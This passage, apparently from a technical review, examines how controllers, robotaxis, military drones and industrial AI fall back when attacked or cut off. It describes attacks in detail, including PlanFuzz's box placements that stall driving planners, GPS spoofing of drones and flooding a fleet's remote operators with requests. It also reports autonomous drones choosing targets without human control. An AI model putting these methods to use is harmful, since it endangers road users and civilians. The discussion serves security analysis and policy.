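The safety controller can start first and fly the drone while the model loads with outside connections off. The timing condition then covers only the 0.1-second restart, but the mission software still has to wait and would run for 1.1 seconds of each 8.2-second cycle, or 13% of the time. A designer could also leave the weights in memory and have a trusted program check them after each restart. At the A6000's rated memory speed, reading 14 GB takes about 18 milliseconds. Nobody seems to have tested this in a machine that restarts on a schedule.

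Loading time hardly matters for slow plants. The warehouse computer could spend 7 extra seconds loading a model every 105 minutes without noticeable loss. Even with the 20-minute GPU server recovery from the second section, the mission software could run about 80% of the time.

### Restarting only after an alarm

Several newer designs restart only when a detector finds something wrong, which avoids most of the constant overhead. *REPOSE* (Banerjee and Hasan, 2026) restarts individual control tasks and clears the memory they used. It relies on the fact that many machines stay safe if a task misses an occasional deadline, for example one in every ten. With the processor 80% busy, the security work added 0.06% overhead, compared with 29% when no deadline could be missed. These figures assume that the detector works correctly. If alarms come too often, the system cannot fit in the restarts, so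 it only warns the operator.

*Chameleon* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) argues that restarting is too slow for safety-critical vehicles. It divides the control software into parts and trains a small neural network to imitate each one. When a detector reports that an intruder has corrupted a part, that part's neural network takes over. The network is unlikely to have the programming flaw that the intruder exploited, because it only does arithmetic on a fixed number of inputs.

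Over five missions under attack, vehicles ended up 7.8 metres from their destination on average, compared with 48.2 metres for an older method that replaces the corrupted part with fixed default values. Anything over 10 metres counted as a failure. Without an attack, the average was 5.4 metres. The protection slowed real vehicles' software by 8.5%. This is good evidence against using default values, but it doesn't show that restarts are too slow, since the vehicles didn't restart under either method. FIRED's 3-millisecond restore suggests that small controllers can restart quickly enough.

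A second computer can also take over during a restart. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of resilience methods, describes passing control among several computers so that one has always restarted recently. This suits machines that need uninterrupted control, such as an aircraft during landing, but the owner has to buy and maintain the extra computers.

### False sensor data

The safety guarantee assumes correct sensor readings. Restarting removes false readings that an intruder's program creates inside the computer, as in the helicopter test. But it does nothing about a jammed sensor or one whose own software is compromised, and the safety controller uses the same sensor after the restart.

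Suppose the drone in the earlier example is hovering at 10 metres, but its altitude sensor reports 14.1. The computer calculates a limit of 1.2 seconds when the true limit is 1.01. An intruder who switches off the motors immediately can therefore crash the drone before the safety controller can save it. As with Simplex, a safety margin can cover only a limited sensor error.

### The flaw that let the intruder in

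A restart removes the intruder's program but not the software flaw that let the intruder in. The trusted copy contains the same flaw, so the same attack can work again as soon as the connections come back. If the timing condition holds, repeated attacks can keep the machine from working but can't destroy it. An intruder may also be able to steal data during each running period.

If the designer has chosen the interval without a guarantee, repetition is more dangerous. Let p be the chance that an intruder causes damage within one running period. After k periods, the chance of damage is

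1 − (1 − p)^k

If an attack has a 1% chance of succeeding in each 20-second period between restarts, the chance that it succeeds at least once within an hour is 84%. Restarts help most against attacks that need a long time to prepare. In an example from Abdi and colleagues, restarts make damage more likely. The attack usually succeeds after either about 30 seconds or about 350 seconds. Restarting every 20 seconds prevents the slow successes but gives the attacker many more chances to succeed within 20 seconds.

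Both FIRED and the helicopter controller therefore change something at random on each restart, such as the order in which tasks run, so that an attack that worked once may fail the next time. On the engine controller, this more than doubled the software's running time, but the computer had enough spare capacity that the engine ran no differently. *Self-Healing by design* (2026) proposes loading a corrected version of the software at the next restart, once the manufacturer has one. That removes the flaw, but it requires a way to replace the trusted copy, which an attacker might also use to install a malicious one.

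A restart also has to discard everything the intruder could have changed. *Trust Without Boundaries* (2026) examines cFS, a widely used software framework for satellites. After a restart, cFS automatically runs the start-up scripts in its permanent memory and can restore data saved by programs, without independently checking the scripts or the data. If an intruder has altered them, the satellite loads the altered versions again.

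A restart that is safe for one computer may not be safe for the whole machine. *A Runtime Decentralized Attestation and Coordinated Repair Framework for Securing Automotive ECUs* (2026) criticizes earlier repair methods for restarting a car's control units without considering the state of the rest of the vehicle. A steering computer might restart safely on a straight road but not halfway round a bend. A car with dozens of control units would need to coordinate their restarts, and the intruder may control one of the units taking part.

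## Driverless cars that stop when something is wrong

Nobody in a driverless car can take over when the automation fails, so the equipment that still works has to stop the car. Braking hard to a stop from 50 km/h takes about two seconds, but finding a good place to stop can take several minutes, during which the car still has to steer and detect what is around it. How much of this it can do depends on which equipment has failed, and an intruder who can disable equipment can choose what fails.

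### From a detour to an emergency stop

*A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (Fu, Groote and colleagues, 2020) describes a car with three control channels. The main channel has the full set of sensors and the learned perception software. The safety channel has simpler software, a few sensors of its own, and a separate controller and network. The emergency channel uses no sensors and can only brake. When something fails, the car switches from normal driving to one of four degraded modes.

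| Mode | What has failed | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Detour | Part of the safety channel | Drives normally to the nearest repair shop |
| Comfort stop | A sensor or driving function in the main channel | Pulls over gently, using the safety channel |
| Safe stop | The main controller's own safety layer, or the main network | Cuts power to the main controller, then pulls over quickly or stops in its lane |
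| Emergency stop | Parts of both channels | Brakes blindly, as hard as it can |

The car makes this detour for repairs while its main channel still works perfectly because, without the safety channel, it could respond to a second fault only by braking blindly. A comfort stop can also begin without any fault, if the car enters conditions that its perception software wasn't designed for.

One mode can lead to another. In an example from the paper, a sensor in the main channel fails, and so does the program that should report it. A second monitor detects that this program has gone silent and shuts down the affected software, and the safety channel starts a comfort stop. The safety controller fails before the car has stopped, so the main controller brakes blindly.

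The researchers checked this logic with a program that explored every state the model could reach, more than a billion in all. It found a fault that road tests would probably have missed. When reports about a broken sensor filled the main network, the command to start a detour couldn't get through, and the system locked up. Smaller versions of the model, with room for only one or two waiting messages, had passed every check. The researchers corrected the fault, and the final model passed every check.

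The proof has limits that matter more for hacking than for wear and tear. It assumes that monitors detect every fault, that the safety channel's network never fails, and that every combination of faults that occurs leaves some degraded mode available. It also assumes that a broken safety controller goes silent. A hacked one might instead use its power to switch off the main controller whenever the intruder liked.

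*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates responses that preserve the task from responses that end it. A runtime filter preserves the task by changing the planner's commands only when they would take the car out of a safe set of states. Fail-safe supervision ends the task by bringing the car to a minimal risk condition. The detour falls between the two, because the car keeps driving normally but doesn't take the passenger to their destination.

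According to this review, most methods for handling faults inside the car switch to a prepared response only after a monitor has identified the fault. Planners increasingly keep several responses open when it is unclear what other road users will do. For example, if an oncoming car might turn across a junction, the planner chooses a path that allows the driverless car either to continue or to stop, and commits to one only when the other driver's intention is clear. A designer could treat possible faults the same way, perhaps by keeping the car in the lane next to the hard shoulder on a road with few places to stop. That would make some trips slower even if nothing failed.

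### Where the car comes to rest

In Fu and colleagues' model, the car counts as safe as soon as a safe stop or an emergency stop begins. This simplification is reasonable for checking the logic, but it leaves out what happens on the road after that.

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped all over Wuhan. A traffic officer estimated that at least 100 cars had stopped (GDN Online), and the fleet in the city numbered over 1,000 (Caixin Global, 2026). Some cars stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, and passengers spent up to two hours in them (Gioino, 2026). The doors opened, but some people were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. One passenger told City News Service that his car had stopped in the middle of a ring road with lorries passing on both sides, and that the car's emergency call system kept disconnecting (*Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis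 Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*).

Police reported no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of stopped cars that other vehicles had hit from behind. The police blamed a "system failure", which Caixin Global says may have triggered the cars' safety stops. If so, the cars stopped as their designers intended, but a hundred of them became obstacles on fast roads at night.

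Other stops were dangerous because of where they happened. In Austin, Texas, an empty car from Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, stopped under the gate of a railway crossing, just short of the tracks, before a train went past. Griffith's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* describes a man who shouted threats at three Waymo passengers and punched the windows for about six minutes. A taxi driver would have driven off, but the car wouldn't move with a person standing so close, and Waymo's staff refused to override it.

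Hard braking can itself injure people. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* summarizes injury records showing that sudden stops and other driving errors caused dozens of sprains and whiplash injuries among test drivers at Waymo and Zoox in one year. Some of the stops at Zoox happened because the driving software had shut down.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who works on the standard that defines levels of driving automation, wants the standard to set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. A level 4 car must deal with its own failures, while a level 3 car may rely on a person. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith writes that a car arguably belongs at level 3 if it pauses in a live lane to wait for remote help in a way that no human driver would. This seems right, because stopping there shifts the risk to the drivers behind.

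### Making a car stop on purpose

If a driverless car stops whenever its software is uncertain, an attacker can stop it by creating uncertainty. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for ways an attacker could do this without hacking anything, using everyday objects such as cardboard boxes and parked bicycles. They found flaws in the planner, the software that decides whether to go, stop or change lanes. These flaws appear even when the perception software reports every object correctly.

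Unnecessary stops are hard to test for because stopping is often the right decision, as when there is a box in the car's lane. The researchers therefore defined conditions under which an object should make no difference, for example because it lies entirely off the road. Their program, PlanFuzz, placed objects that met these conditions, measured how close the planner's code came to changing its decision, and moved the objects to bring the code closer to that change.

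PlanFuzz tested three planners from two open-source driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware, starting from 11,912 simulated situations, and found nine flaws. Seven could stop a car permanently, one could keep it from reaching its destination in another way, and one could cause an emergency stop. PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find each flaw, while a general-purpose testing tool found none in 24 hours.

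The simplest attack uses two boxes, one on each side of the road. Autoware required 1.2 metres of free space on each side of the car, so boxes up to 4.35 metres apart made it treat the road as blocked. In a narrow lane of 2.7 metres, each box could stand more than 80 centimetres outside it. The simulated car stopped about 10 metres before the boxes and was still there half an hour later. The researchers also drove a real car by hand past a box and a rubbish bin in a car park. When they ran Autoware on the car's lidar data, it output a decision to stop in every frame.

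Apollo had a similar weakness at junctions where every driver has to stop and the first to arrive goes first. It treated a bicycle parked within 5 metres of the centre of a lane as a vehicle waiting its turn, so two parked bicycles could keep the car stopped forever at an otherwise empty junction. In a third attack, an ordinary vehicle followed the car closely, and Apollo treated the adjacent lane as occupied and abandoned the lane change.

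Only one of the nine flaws looked like a programming mistake. The other eight came from safety margins that were too wide or from overly pessimistic guesses about what others would do. These eight are hard to fix because a narrower margin might let the car hit someone. Wan and colleagues suggest margins that shrink as the car slows. For example, a car moving at walking pace could probably pass between the boxes safely. But nobody had yet worked out how to set such margins for every kind of road.

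This attacker uses real objects, but an intruder in the car's computers could get the same result by adding two false boxes to the list of detected objects. Wan and colleagues expect that such an attacker could trigger more flaws than they found, but they didn't test this. An induced stop is less likely to kill someone than the delayed perception described earlier. It may also be harder to trace, because the planner's records would show a sensible reaction to an obstacle.

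Real robotaxis have proved easy to obstruct by cruder methods. In July 2025, a prankster in San Francisco had 50 people order Waymo cars to the same dead-end street. The participants only used the ordinary app, although Gadget Review titled its article *Hackers Block US Road With 50 Self-Driving Cars in Cyber Attack*. Waymo stopped offering rides within two blocks of the street for several hours.

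There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a hacker taking over or stopping a whole robotaxi fleet. That is weak evidence of safety, because these fleets are new and companies don't always publish the causes of their outages. Interviewed by 林 (2026) in *無人計程車最大風險是駭客 專家：仍比人類開車安全*, the transport engineer Kara Kockelman considers hacking the biggest risk of driverless cars and thinks malicious software could force them to stand still until someone fixes the problem. She also thinks well-supported driverless cars could be five or even ten times as safe as human drivers.

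### The San Francisco power cut

Accidental outages give some idea of what an attack on a fleet might do. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they passed through about 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends a request for a remote worker to confirm that it may go, and it waits until someone answers.

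Waymo (2026) gave the timeline in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. The first signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo started returning cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. the requests for confirmation rose far above normal, and answers took longer. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back. It resumed most of the service the next day.

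Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in which, by the regulator's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. Many cars must have stopped more than once, so several accounts, including the one from SFCTA, the county's transport authority, are wrong to report more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo says ordinary congestion caused some of the stops.

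More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. People had to fetch the remaining cars, about 60 of them. Waymo wouldn't tell the city how long its cars had blocked traffic, so the total delay is unknown. SFCTA reports that one car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and that others got in firefighters' way at two fires, including the one at the substation. An emergency dispatcher who called Waymo's hotline spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

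Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Hundreds of cars shared the remote workers as a fallback, and the power cut made many cars need them at once. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that mobile networks failed too, which could have cut cars off from remote help altogether.

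Waymo told the city in March 2026 that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars. A rough calculation shows how suddenly such an arrangement can fail. Let N be the number of cars, X the number of requests that the operators can answer per minute, and Z the number of minutes a car drives between requests. If the operators can't keep up, each request takes about

N/X − Z

minutes. Suppose all 70 operators are on duty and each needs 30 seconds per request, so that X is 140. As long as the cars ask less than once every 21 minutes, there is hardly any queue. If they ask every 10 minutes, each one waits about 11 minutes, and some 1,600 of the 3,000 cars are standing still at any moment.

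The 30 seconds and the request rates are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. An attacker who made every car ask for help about twice as often as the operators can handle would stop half the fleet without disabling any car. A good queueing system would reduce the damage by first answering the cars that block an ambulance or another robotaxi. Smith suspects that the industry's systems for sorting and assigning requests are inadequate, which could make delays much longer than the staff shortage alone would.

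Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they request fewer confirmations. Waymo promised that an update would let the cars cross junctions with dark signals "more decisively" (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). These changes make the cars less dependent on people and would probably have helped in December. But Waymo also has to protect the blackout setting from intruders, because it makes cars less hesitant at junctions.

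In a later stoppage, in July 2026, Waymo cars idling in holiday traffic ran out of battery and blocked the road for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). An electric car that keeps its computers running while it waits for help can therefore drain its battery and turn a temporary stop into one that needs a tow truck.

### What the rules require

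Two United Nations regulations, which the European Union, Japan and others apply, deal with parts of this problem. Regulation 155 covers cybersecurity. Before a carmaker can sell a new type of vehicle, it must show that it has a system for identifying and reducing the risk of attacks, and for detecting and responding to attacks on cars already on the road. The regulation doesn't prescribe how a hacked car should stop.

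Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which a driver sits at the wheel but doesn't have to watch the road. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car has to slow down and stop with its hazard lights on, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared. The first version had the car stop in its own lane, but later amendments allow it to change lanes to try to reach the hard shoulder. Because the regulation is written for cars with a driver, it offers little guidance for driverless robotaxis.

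Neither regulation applies in the United States. According to Gioino, the country still had no federal law on driverless cars in May 2026, and the proposed SELF DRIVE Act was only a draft. Since July 2026, a California law has required operators to staff a phone line on which emergency workers can reach a person within 30 seconds. That would be about a hundred times faster than the dispatcher's 53 minutes, but the law doesn't guarantee that anyone can then move the car. After the power cut, CBT News reported that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles was also developing rules for remote operators.

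### Stopping or carrying on

Stopping when in doubt makes the most sense for a single car. Brakes are simple, and blind braking needs no sensor data that an intruder could falsify. In Fu and colleagues' design, however, the command to brake still travels over the main network. A stopped car usually causes little harm, while a car that keeps driving with corrupted perception may kill someone. For an isolated fault on a quiet street, a second driving system would probably add little.

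Fleets change this because the cars share software, servers and remote staff. A fault or an intruder in any of these can stop hundreds of cars at once. Once the side streets are full, each additional stopped car does more harm than the last. Recovery crews also have to get through the traffic jam the cars have caused.

Making the cars less likely to stop doesn't solve the problem either, because it exchanges one kind of failure for the other. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars in May 2026 after one of them drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that in November, the company's cars blocked flooded streets in San Francisco and it paused its service there. The same month, Waymo issued another recall because its cars had trouble with closed motorway lanes and junctions where police direct the traffic.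 Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes one incident in which a car tried to drive past a police vehicle that was deliberately holding back traffic.

Redundant equipment can reduce both, but it adds cost. Aircraft such as the Boeing 777 have three complete channels and a device that compares their outputs. Fu and colleagues consider this too expensive for cars, so their safety channel has fewer sensors and simpler software than the main one. They argue that this makes it cheaper but give no prices. There seem to be few public cost comparisons between fail-operational cars and cars that can only stop.

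Suppose, as an invented example, that a safety channel costs $1,000 per car per year, or $1 million for a fleet of 1,000. If it prevents one outage a year in which 100 cars stop on the road, it has to save an average of $10,000 per stopped car to be worth the money. Two hours of lost fares and an angry passenger would cost far less than that, but a serious crash on an elevated road could cost more than $1 million. As with the decision rule in the first section, whether the channel is worth the money depends mostly on how bad the worst stops are.

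However, the backup only has to get the car out of traffic, not finish the trip. That may mean a few minutes of slow driving to a side street or a hard shoulder. Such a backup seems worth paying for in any robotaxi that uses fast roads, provided that it can do this without the operator's servers or remote staff. A second computer that ran the same software and waited for the same confirmation would have stopped in San Francisco just as the first did.

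The backup does not help if the order to stop comes from the operator. During the power cut, Waymo directed its fleet to pull over and park, and any operator needs a command like this in case its cars become dangerous. An intruder who could forge it could take a city's robotaxis out of service in minutes. Cars could require confirmation from a second, independent system before obeying the command, or pull over a few at a time to keep the roads clear. Both precautions would delay a genuine order to stop cars that an intruder was already driving.

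## Military drones that lose their link or satellite navigation

A driverless car that loses contact with its operator can stop and wait for help. If a military drone did the same, an opponent could defeat it just by cutting the link. Some drones therefore have the AI take over when they can no longer reach their human pilot, whereas in the systems described in earlier sections, a simple fallback takes over from the AI.

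Most military drones depend on two kinds of radio signal. The control link carries the pilot's commands to the drone and video back to the pilot, and signals from navigation satellites such as GPS let the drone calculate its position. Jamming drowns out one of these signals so that the drone no longer receives it, which is a loss of availability. Spoofing makes the drone accept a false satellite signal and calculate a wrong position, which is a loss of integrity. Both are platform compromises, although neither requires breaking into the drone's computer.

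### What a drone does when nobody is steering

The manufacturer or the crew decides before take-off what the drone will do if the link fails. The drone usually waits a few seconds in case the link returns, then does one of five things.

| Response | What it saves | What it loses | How an opponent can exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hover or circle | The chance to resume the mission; human control over any attack | Time and battery charge, and eventually the aircraft | Wait until the battery is empty, or shoot at an easy target |
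| Land | Human control over any attack | The mission and often the aircraft | Collect the drone intact |
| Return to base | The aircraft; human control over any attack | The mission | Follow it to its crew, or falsify its position so that it lands elsewhere |
| Continue the planned route | The mission, if the target stays put | The chance to change or cancel the plan | Move the target, or falsify the position so that the route shifts |
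| Act on onboard AI | The mission, even against a moving target | Some or all human control over the use of force | Deceive the AI with decoys or camouflage |

The first three responses resemble the fail-safe designs in the first section, but none of them is really safe for a drone over enemy territory. If the drone lands, the enemy may capture its technology and possibly its explosives.

A drone also needs a correct position to return to base or follow a route. If a false signal places the drone 5 kilometres east of where it really is, it will fly home until its calculated position matches the base's, then land 5 kilometres west of the base.

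The drone can check the satellites against its own motion sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. From these it estimates how far it has travelled, but small errors accumulate quickly. A constant error b in the measured acceleration produces, after a time t, a position error of

½bt²

If b is 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity, the estimate is off by 18 metres after one minute and by 1.8 kilometres after ten. The drone can therefore recognize a sudden jump of 20 kilometres as false, but not a false position within the estimate's margin of error. A camera that compares the ground with stored pictures can correct the drift, but it adds weight and computation and is of little use over water, in fog, or where shelling has changed the landscape.

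### The drone that came down in Iran

In December 2011, Iran displayed an American RQ-170, an unarmed stealth drone used for reconnaissance. The aircraft looked almost undamaged. The United States admitted losing a drone and asked for it back, but the two countries have never agreed on how Iran got it.

An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that month that Iranian specialists had cut the drone's control link, which made it fly home on autopilot. He claimed they had then falsified its position so that it landed in Iran as if it had reached its base in Afghanistan. American officials blamed a malfunction.

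The drone's condition fits the engineer's account, since an aircraft that falls out of the sky rarely survives in one piece. Steering a drone with false GPS signals is also feasible in principle. In 2012, a University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys falsified the position of a small helicopter drone in an authorized test, and the drone sank towards the ground until a safety pilot took over. But that drone relied on the civilian GPS signal, and American military aircraft can use an encrypted one that is much harder to imitate. Landing a drone this way would also require precision, because an error of a few metres in height can wreck a landing. The engineer was anonymous, and his government had a reason to boast. The American government also had a reason not to admit that someone had steered its aircraft away. Neither side has published flight data that would confirm or refute the engineer's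 account.

The RQ-170 incident is therefore weak evidence that anyone has captured a military drone by spoofing, but it shows what an opponent gains when a lost drone comes down intact, whatever the cause.

### Guidance for the last few hundred metres

The war in Ukraine has made jamming an everyday problem. Both armies use large numbers of small, cheap attack drones whose pilots steer by watching live video from the drone's camera. The link tends to fail just before the drone reaches its target, because the pilot's signal is weakest there, the drone may have dropped behind trees or a hill, and jammers are usually placed close to whatever they protect.

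Terminal guidance is meant to cover this last stretch:

1. The pilot flies the drone until the target appears in the video.
2. The pilot marks the target on the screen.
3. Software on the drone follows the marked object from picture to picture and steers towards it.
4. If the link fails, the drone carries on without the pilot.

A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers the last 500 metres to its target in 25 seconds. A person has chosen the target, but it may be impossible for anyone to call off the attack during those 25 seconds. The software may also follow the wrong object if smoke hides the target or a similar vehicle drives past it.

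Kateryna Bondar, of the American think tank CSIS, reported in March 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At those rates, a hit takes 5 to 10 drones without guidance and fewer than two with it. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, of the British think tank RUSI, reported in February 2025 that 60–80% of Ukraine's small attack drones overall failed to reach their targets, so 20–40% reached them. If the success rate for unguided drones is closer to 20–40%, guidance adds less than Bondar's figures suggest.

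Neither estimate comes from a controlled test. Bondar relied heavily on interviews with people in Ukraine's armed forces and defence industry, some of whom sell guidance systems. Units may also give their best equipment to their best pilots.

The hit rate also depends on which launches are counted. Suppose an army launches 100 drones and loses 60 before the pilots can mark a target. Terminal guidance can't help those 60, but it brings 80% of the other 40 to their targets, for 32 hits. The manufacturer can truthfully report a hit rate of 80%, although only 32% of the drones launched hit their targets.

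The difference matters when an army decides what to buy. Let C be the price of a drone, m the extra price of guidance, and p₁ and p₂ the hit rates without and with it. Guidance lowers the cost per hit if

m/C < p₂/p₁ − 1

If guidance raises the hit rate from 15% to 75%, it is worth buying even if it costs nearly four times as much as the drone. If it raises the rate only from 25% to 32%, it is worth at most 28% of the drone's price. It is quite believable that guidance improves the hit rate, since it removes a common cause of failure, but the 80% figure is not a sound basis for a budget.

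Both armies also use drones that trail a thin optical fibre behind them. Radio jamming doesn't affect the fibre, so the pilot can see the target and break off the attack until impact. But the drone has to carry the spool, can't fly further than the fibre reaches, and loses its link if the fibre snaps. Armies that want to keep a person in control can therefore use fibre instead of autonomy, at least over short distances.

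### Reports of drones that chose their own targets

Choosing a target without human input is a much bigger step than following one that a pilot has marked. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes two cases from 2026. In June, the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy claimed that ten drones without a communications link had used onboard AI to find and attack targets, reportedly killing Russian soldiers. In July, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. The wreck contained cameras and an Nvidia chip but apparently no antenna, and Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that the drone had flown fully autonomously.

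The first claim comes from someone who develops such drones, so it needs independent confirmation. Physical evidence supports the second. A drone without an antenna can't receive an order to turn back, but the missing antenna doesn't show who or what chose the target. The drone may have searched for a target itself, or it may have used its cameras to navigate to a place a person had selected before take-off.

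### What the American directive requires

The main American policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year. The department's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the 2023 text in mid-August, and there seems to be no public sign of a replacement since then.

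The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires protection against tampering and hacking in proportion to the harm that an intruder or an unintended attack could cause. Testers have to run repeated cyber tests to confirm that the weapon is "resilient and survivable in contested cyberspace", and any AI in it has to withstand spoofing. For weapons that need senior approval, developers must also show before deployment that they can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves. The directive sets no numerical thresholds for these requirements, and it doesn't apply to unarmed aircraft such as the RQ-170.

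The directive's rule on ending an attack is more specific. A weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing. A drone that has lost its link can't get that input, so in that case it must end the attack. If it can still hit the marked vehicle within its limits, the directive lets it continue without the link.

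Spoofing makes this rule harder to apply. A spoofed drone may calculate that it is inside the permitted area when it is over a village outside it. On a strict reading, a drone should stop when there is reason to doubt its position, because it can't confirm that it is within its limits, but this requirement isn't explicit in the directive.

The 2012 version had a separate rule for lost communications. If semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned craft lost contact, the Department of Defense required that they be unable to select and attack targets that an authorized person had not already chosen. The 2023 version has no such sentence, though its definitions have some of the same effect. A semi-autonomous weapon is one intended to attack only targets that an operator has selected, and terminal guidance towards such a target is allowed. A drone meant to choose new targets once its link fails counts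 as autonomous. It generally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before deployment, although the deputy secretary can waive this in an urgent case.

Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the revision, called the changes "relatively minor", according to Breaking Defense. He also stressed that the directive doesn't forbid any particular weapon or cover early research. It is best understood as a set of design requirements and an approval procedure.

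How firmly it holds in practice is less clear. Just Security points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Whether a human chooses the target for such a drone may depend on a software setting, which a unit under pressure could change and an intruder might change too. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would go further and treat the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system. This makes sense for security, because an intruder who alters a target list on a server doesn't need to touch the drone.

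Congress's audit office asked officials about 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. These answers don't prove that anyone broke the directive, because the principles come from a separate memo and some projects were at an early stage. But a weapon that nobody monitors could keep failing in the same way for a long time.

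### Should lost contact end the attack?

The case for stopping is that the pilot approved the attack based on what was visible at the time. Half a minute later, the soldiers in the vehicle may have surrendered, or an ambulance may have pulled up beside it. Jamming cuts off the one person who could notice and call off the attack. It is also a warning that someone may be interfering with the drone's navigation, so the drone loses supervision just when its own data are least reliable. The directive lists jamming, spoofing and hacking among the possible causes of failure, and Human Rights Watch (2023) reads this list as recognizing how many weaknesses these weapons have.

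However, if a weapon always stops when jammed, any opponent who can jam it can stop it, which is an induced trip. Assuming constant attack is usually too pessimistic, but it is close to the truth near a jammed front line, so a weapon whose fallback is to abandon the mission would achieve almost nothing there. The directive defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission, and adds that it doesn't mean "never engaging targets". Armies have also long used weapons that they can't recall, including artillery shells, which have no link to lose, and many missiles that steer themselves after launch.

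The comparison with shells and missiles works well for terminal guidance but badly for a drone that searches. In 25 seconds, relatively little can change around a target that a person has just seen. A drone that searches for 20 minutes at 20 metres per second flies 24 kilometres and may meet people and vehicles that no one on its own side has looked at. Bondar's figures are the best argument for autonomy here, but they don't show that drones need to choose their own targets. A drone that only finishes an attack a person has started should provide much of the benefit.

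Jamming also justifies autonomy only while the link is down, but some military planners want more than that. The speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems", according to American targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 and reported in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. That argument would remove the person even when the link works. The Pentagon responded that a human is always involved in critical decisions. In September, American and Russian diplomats got a requirement for human checks on certain AI-selected targets removed from a draft United Nations text, as Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* reports, citing The Washington Post.

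A reasonable compromise would let a drone without contact attack only the target its pilot had marked, and only for a short time. The 2012 rule already included the restriction on targets. A time limit is useful because the drone can measure it with its own clock, whereas a limit on area relies on position data that an opponent may have falsified. One minute would be enough for most terminal guidance but would prevent a 20-minute search.

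## AI in industrial and nuclear plants: falling back to conventional control

Factories, power stations and waterworks ran automatically long before they used machine learning, so they usually already have a fallback. For example, a programmable logic controller (a small, rugged computer that follows fixed rules) opens a valve when a tank is too full, and an operator can often open it by hand. An owner who adds AI has to decide how closely to connect it to this older equipment, and whether to keep the equipment and the people who understand it once the AI works well.

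*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint advice from nine security agencies in seven countries, including the American CISA and NSA and Australia's ACSC. Operational technology means the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. The agencies recommend sending data out of the plant without giving the AI lasting access to the plant, limiting what the AI can control without a person, setting thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, and planning how to bypass or replace the AI.

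The guidance is voluntary and doesn't estimate how much of AI's benefit these protections take away. Its only performance figures are targets in a fictional example, such as 25% less downtime. In its announcement, NSA (2025) told owners to add AI only where the benefits clearly outweigh the risks, but owners can't make that comparison without such an estimate, which mostly has to be inferred from how plants work.

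### Keeping the AI outside the plant network

Many industrial AI products run on a supplier's servers. If the supplier can log in to the plant to collect data, so can an intruder who has broken into the supplier. CISA therefore prefers designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI has no permanent access to the plant. For data going to business networks, it recommends one-way transfer through intermediate storage that staff can audit. The strictest method is a data diode, which has a light source on the plant's side and only a light sensor on the other, so no software flaw can make it carry data backwards.

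An intruder who takes over the AI can switch it off or falsify its advice, but can't use it to operate the valves. The conventional controllers keep running.

The AI no longer gets fully up-to-date data, although the guidance doesn't say how much this matters. Its fictional example is a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. If the plant sent readings every five minutes, the gap between them would be about 0.01% of that time. But a model that has to steady a turbine within seconds couldn't work this way. The AI also can't request an extra reading when something looks odd, and someone has to carry its advice back into the plant.

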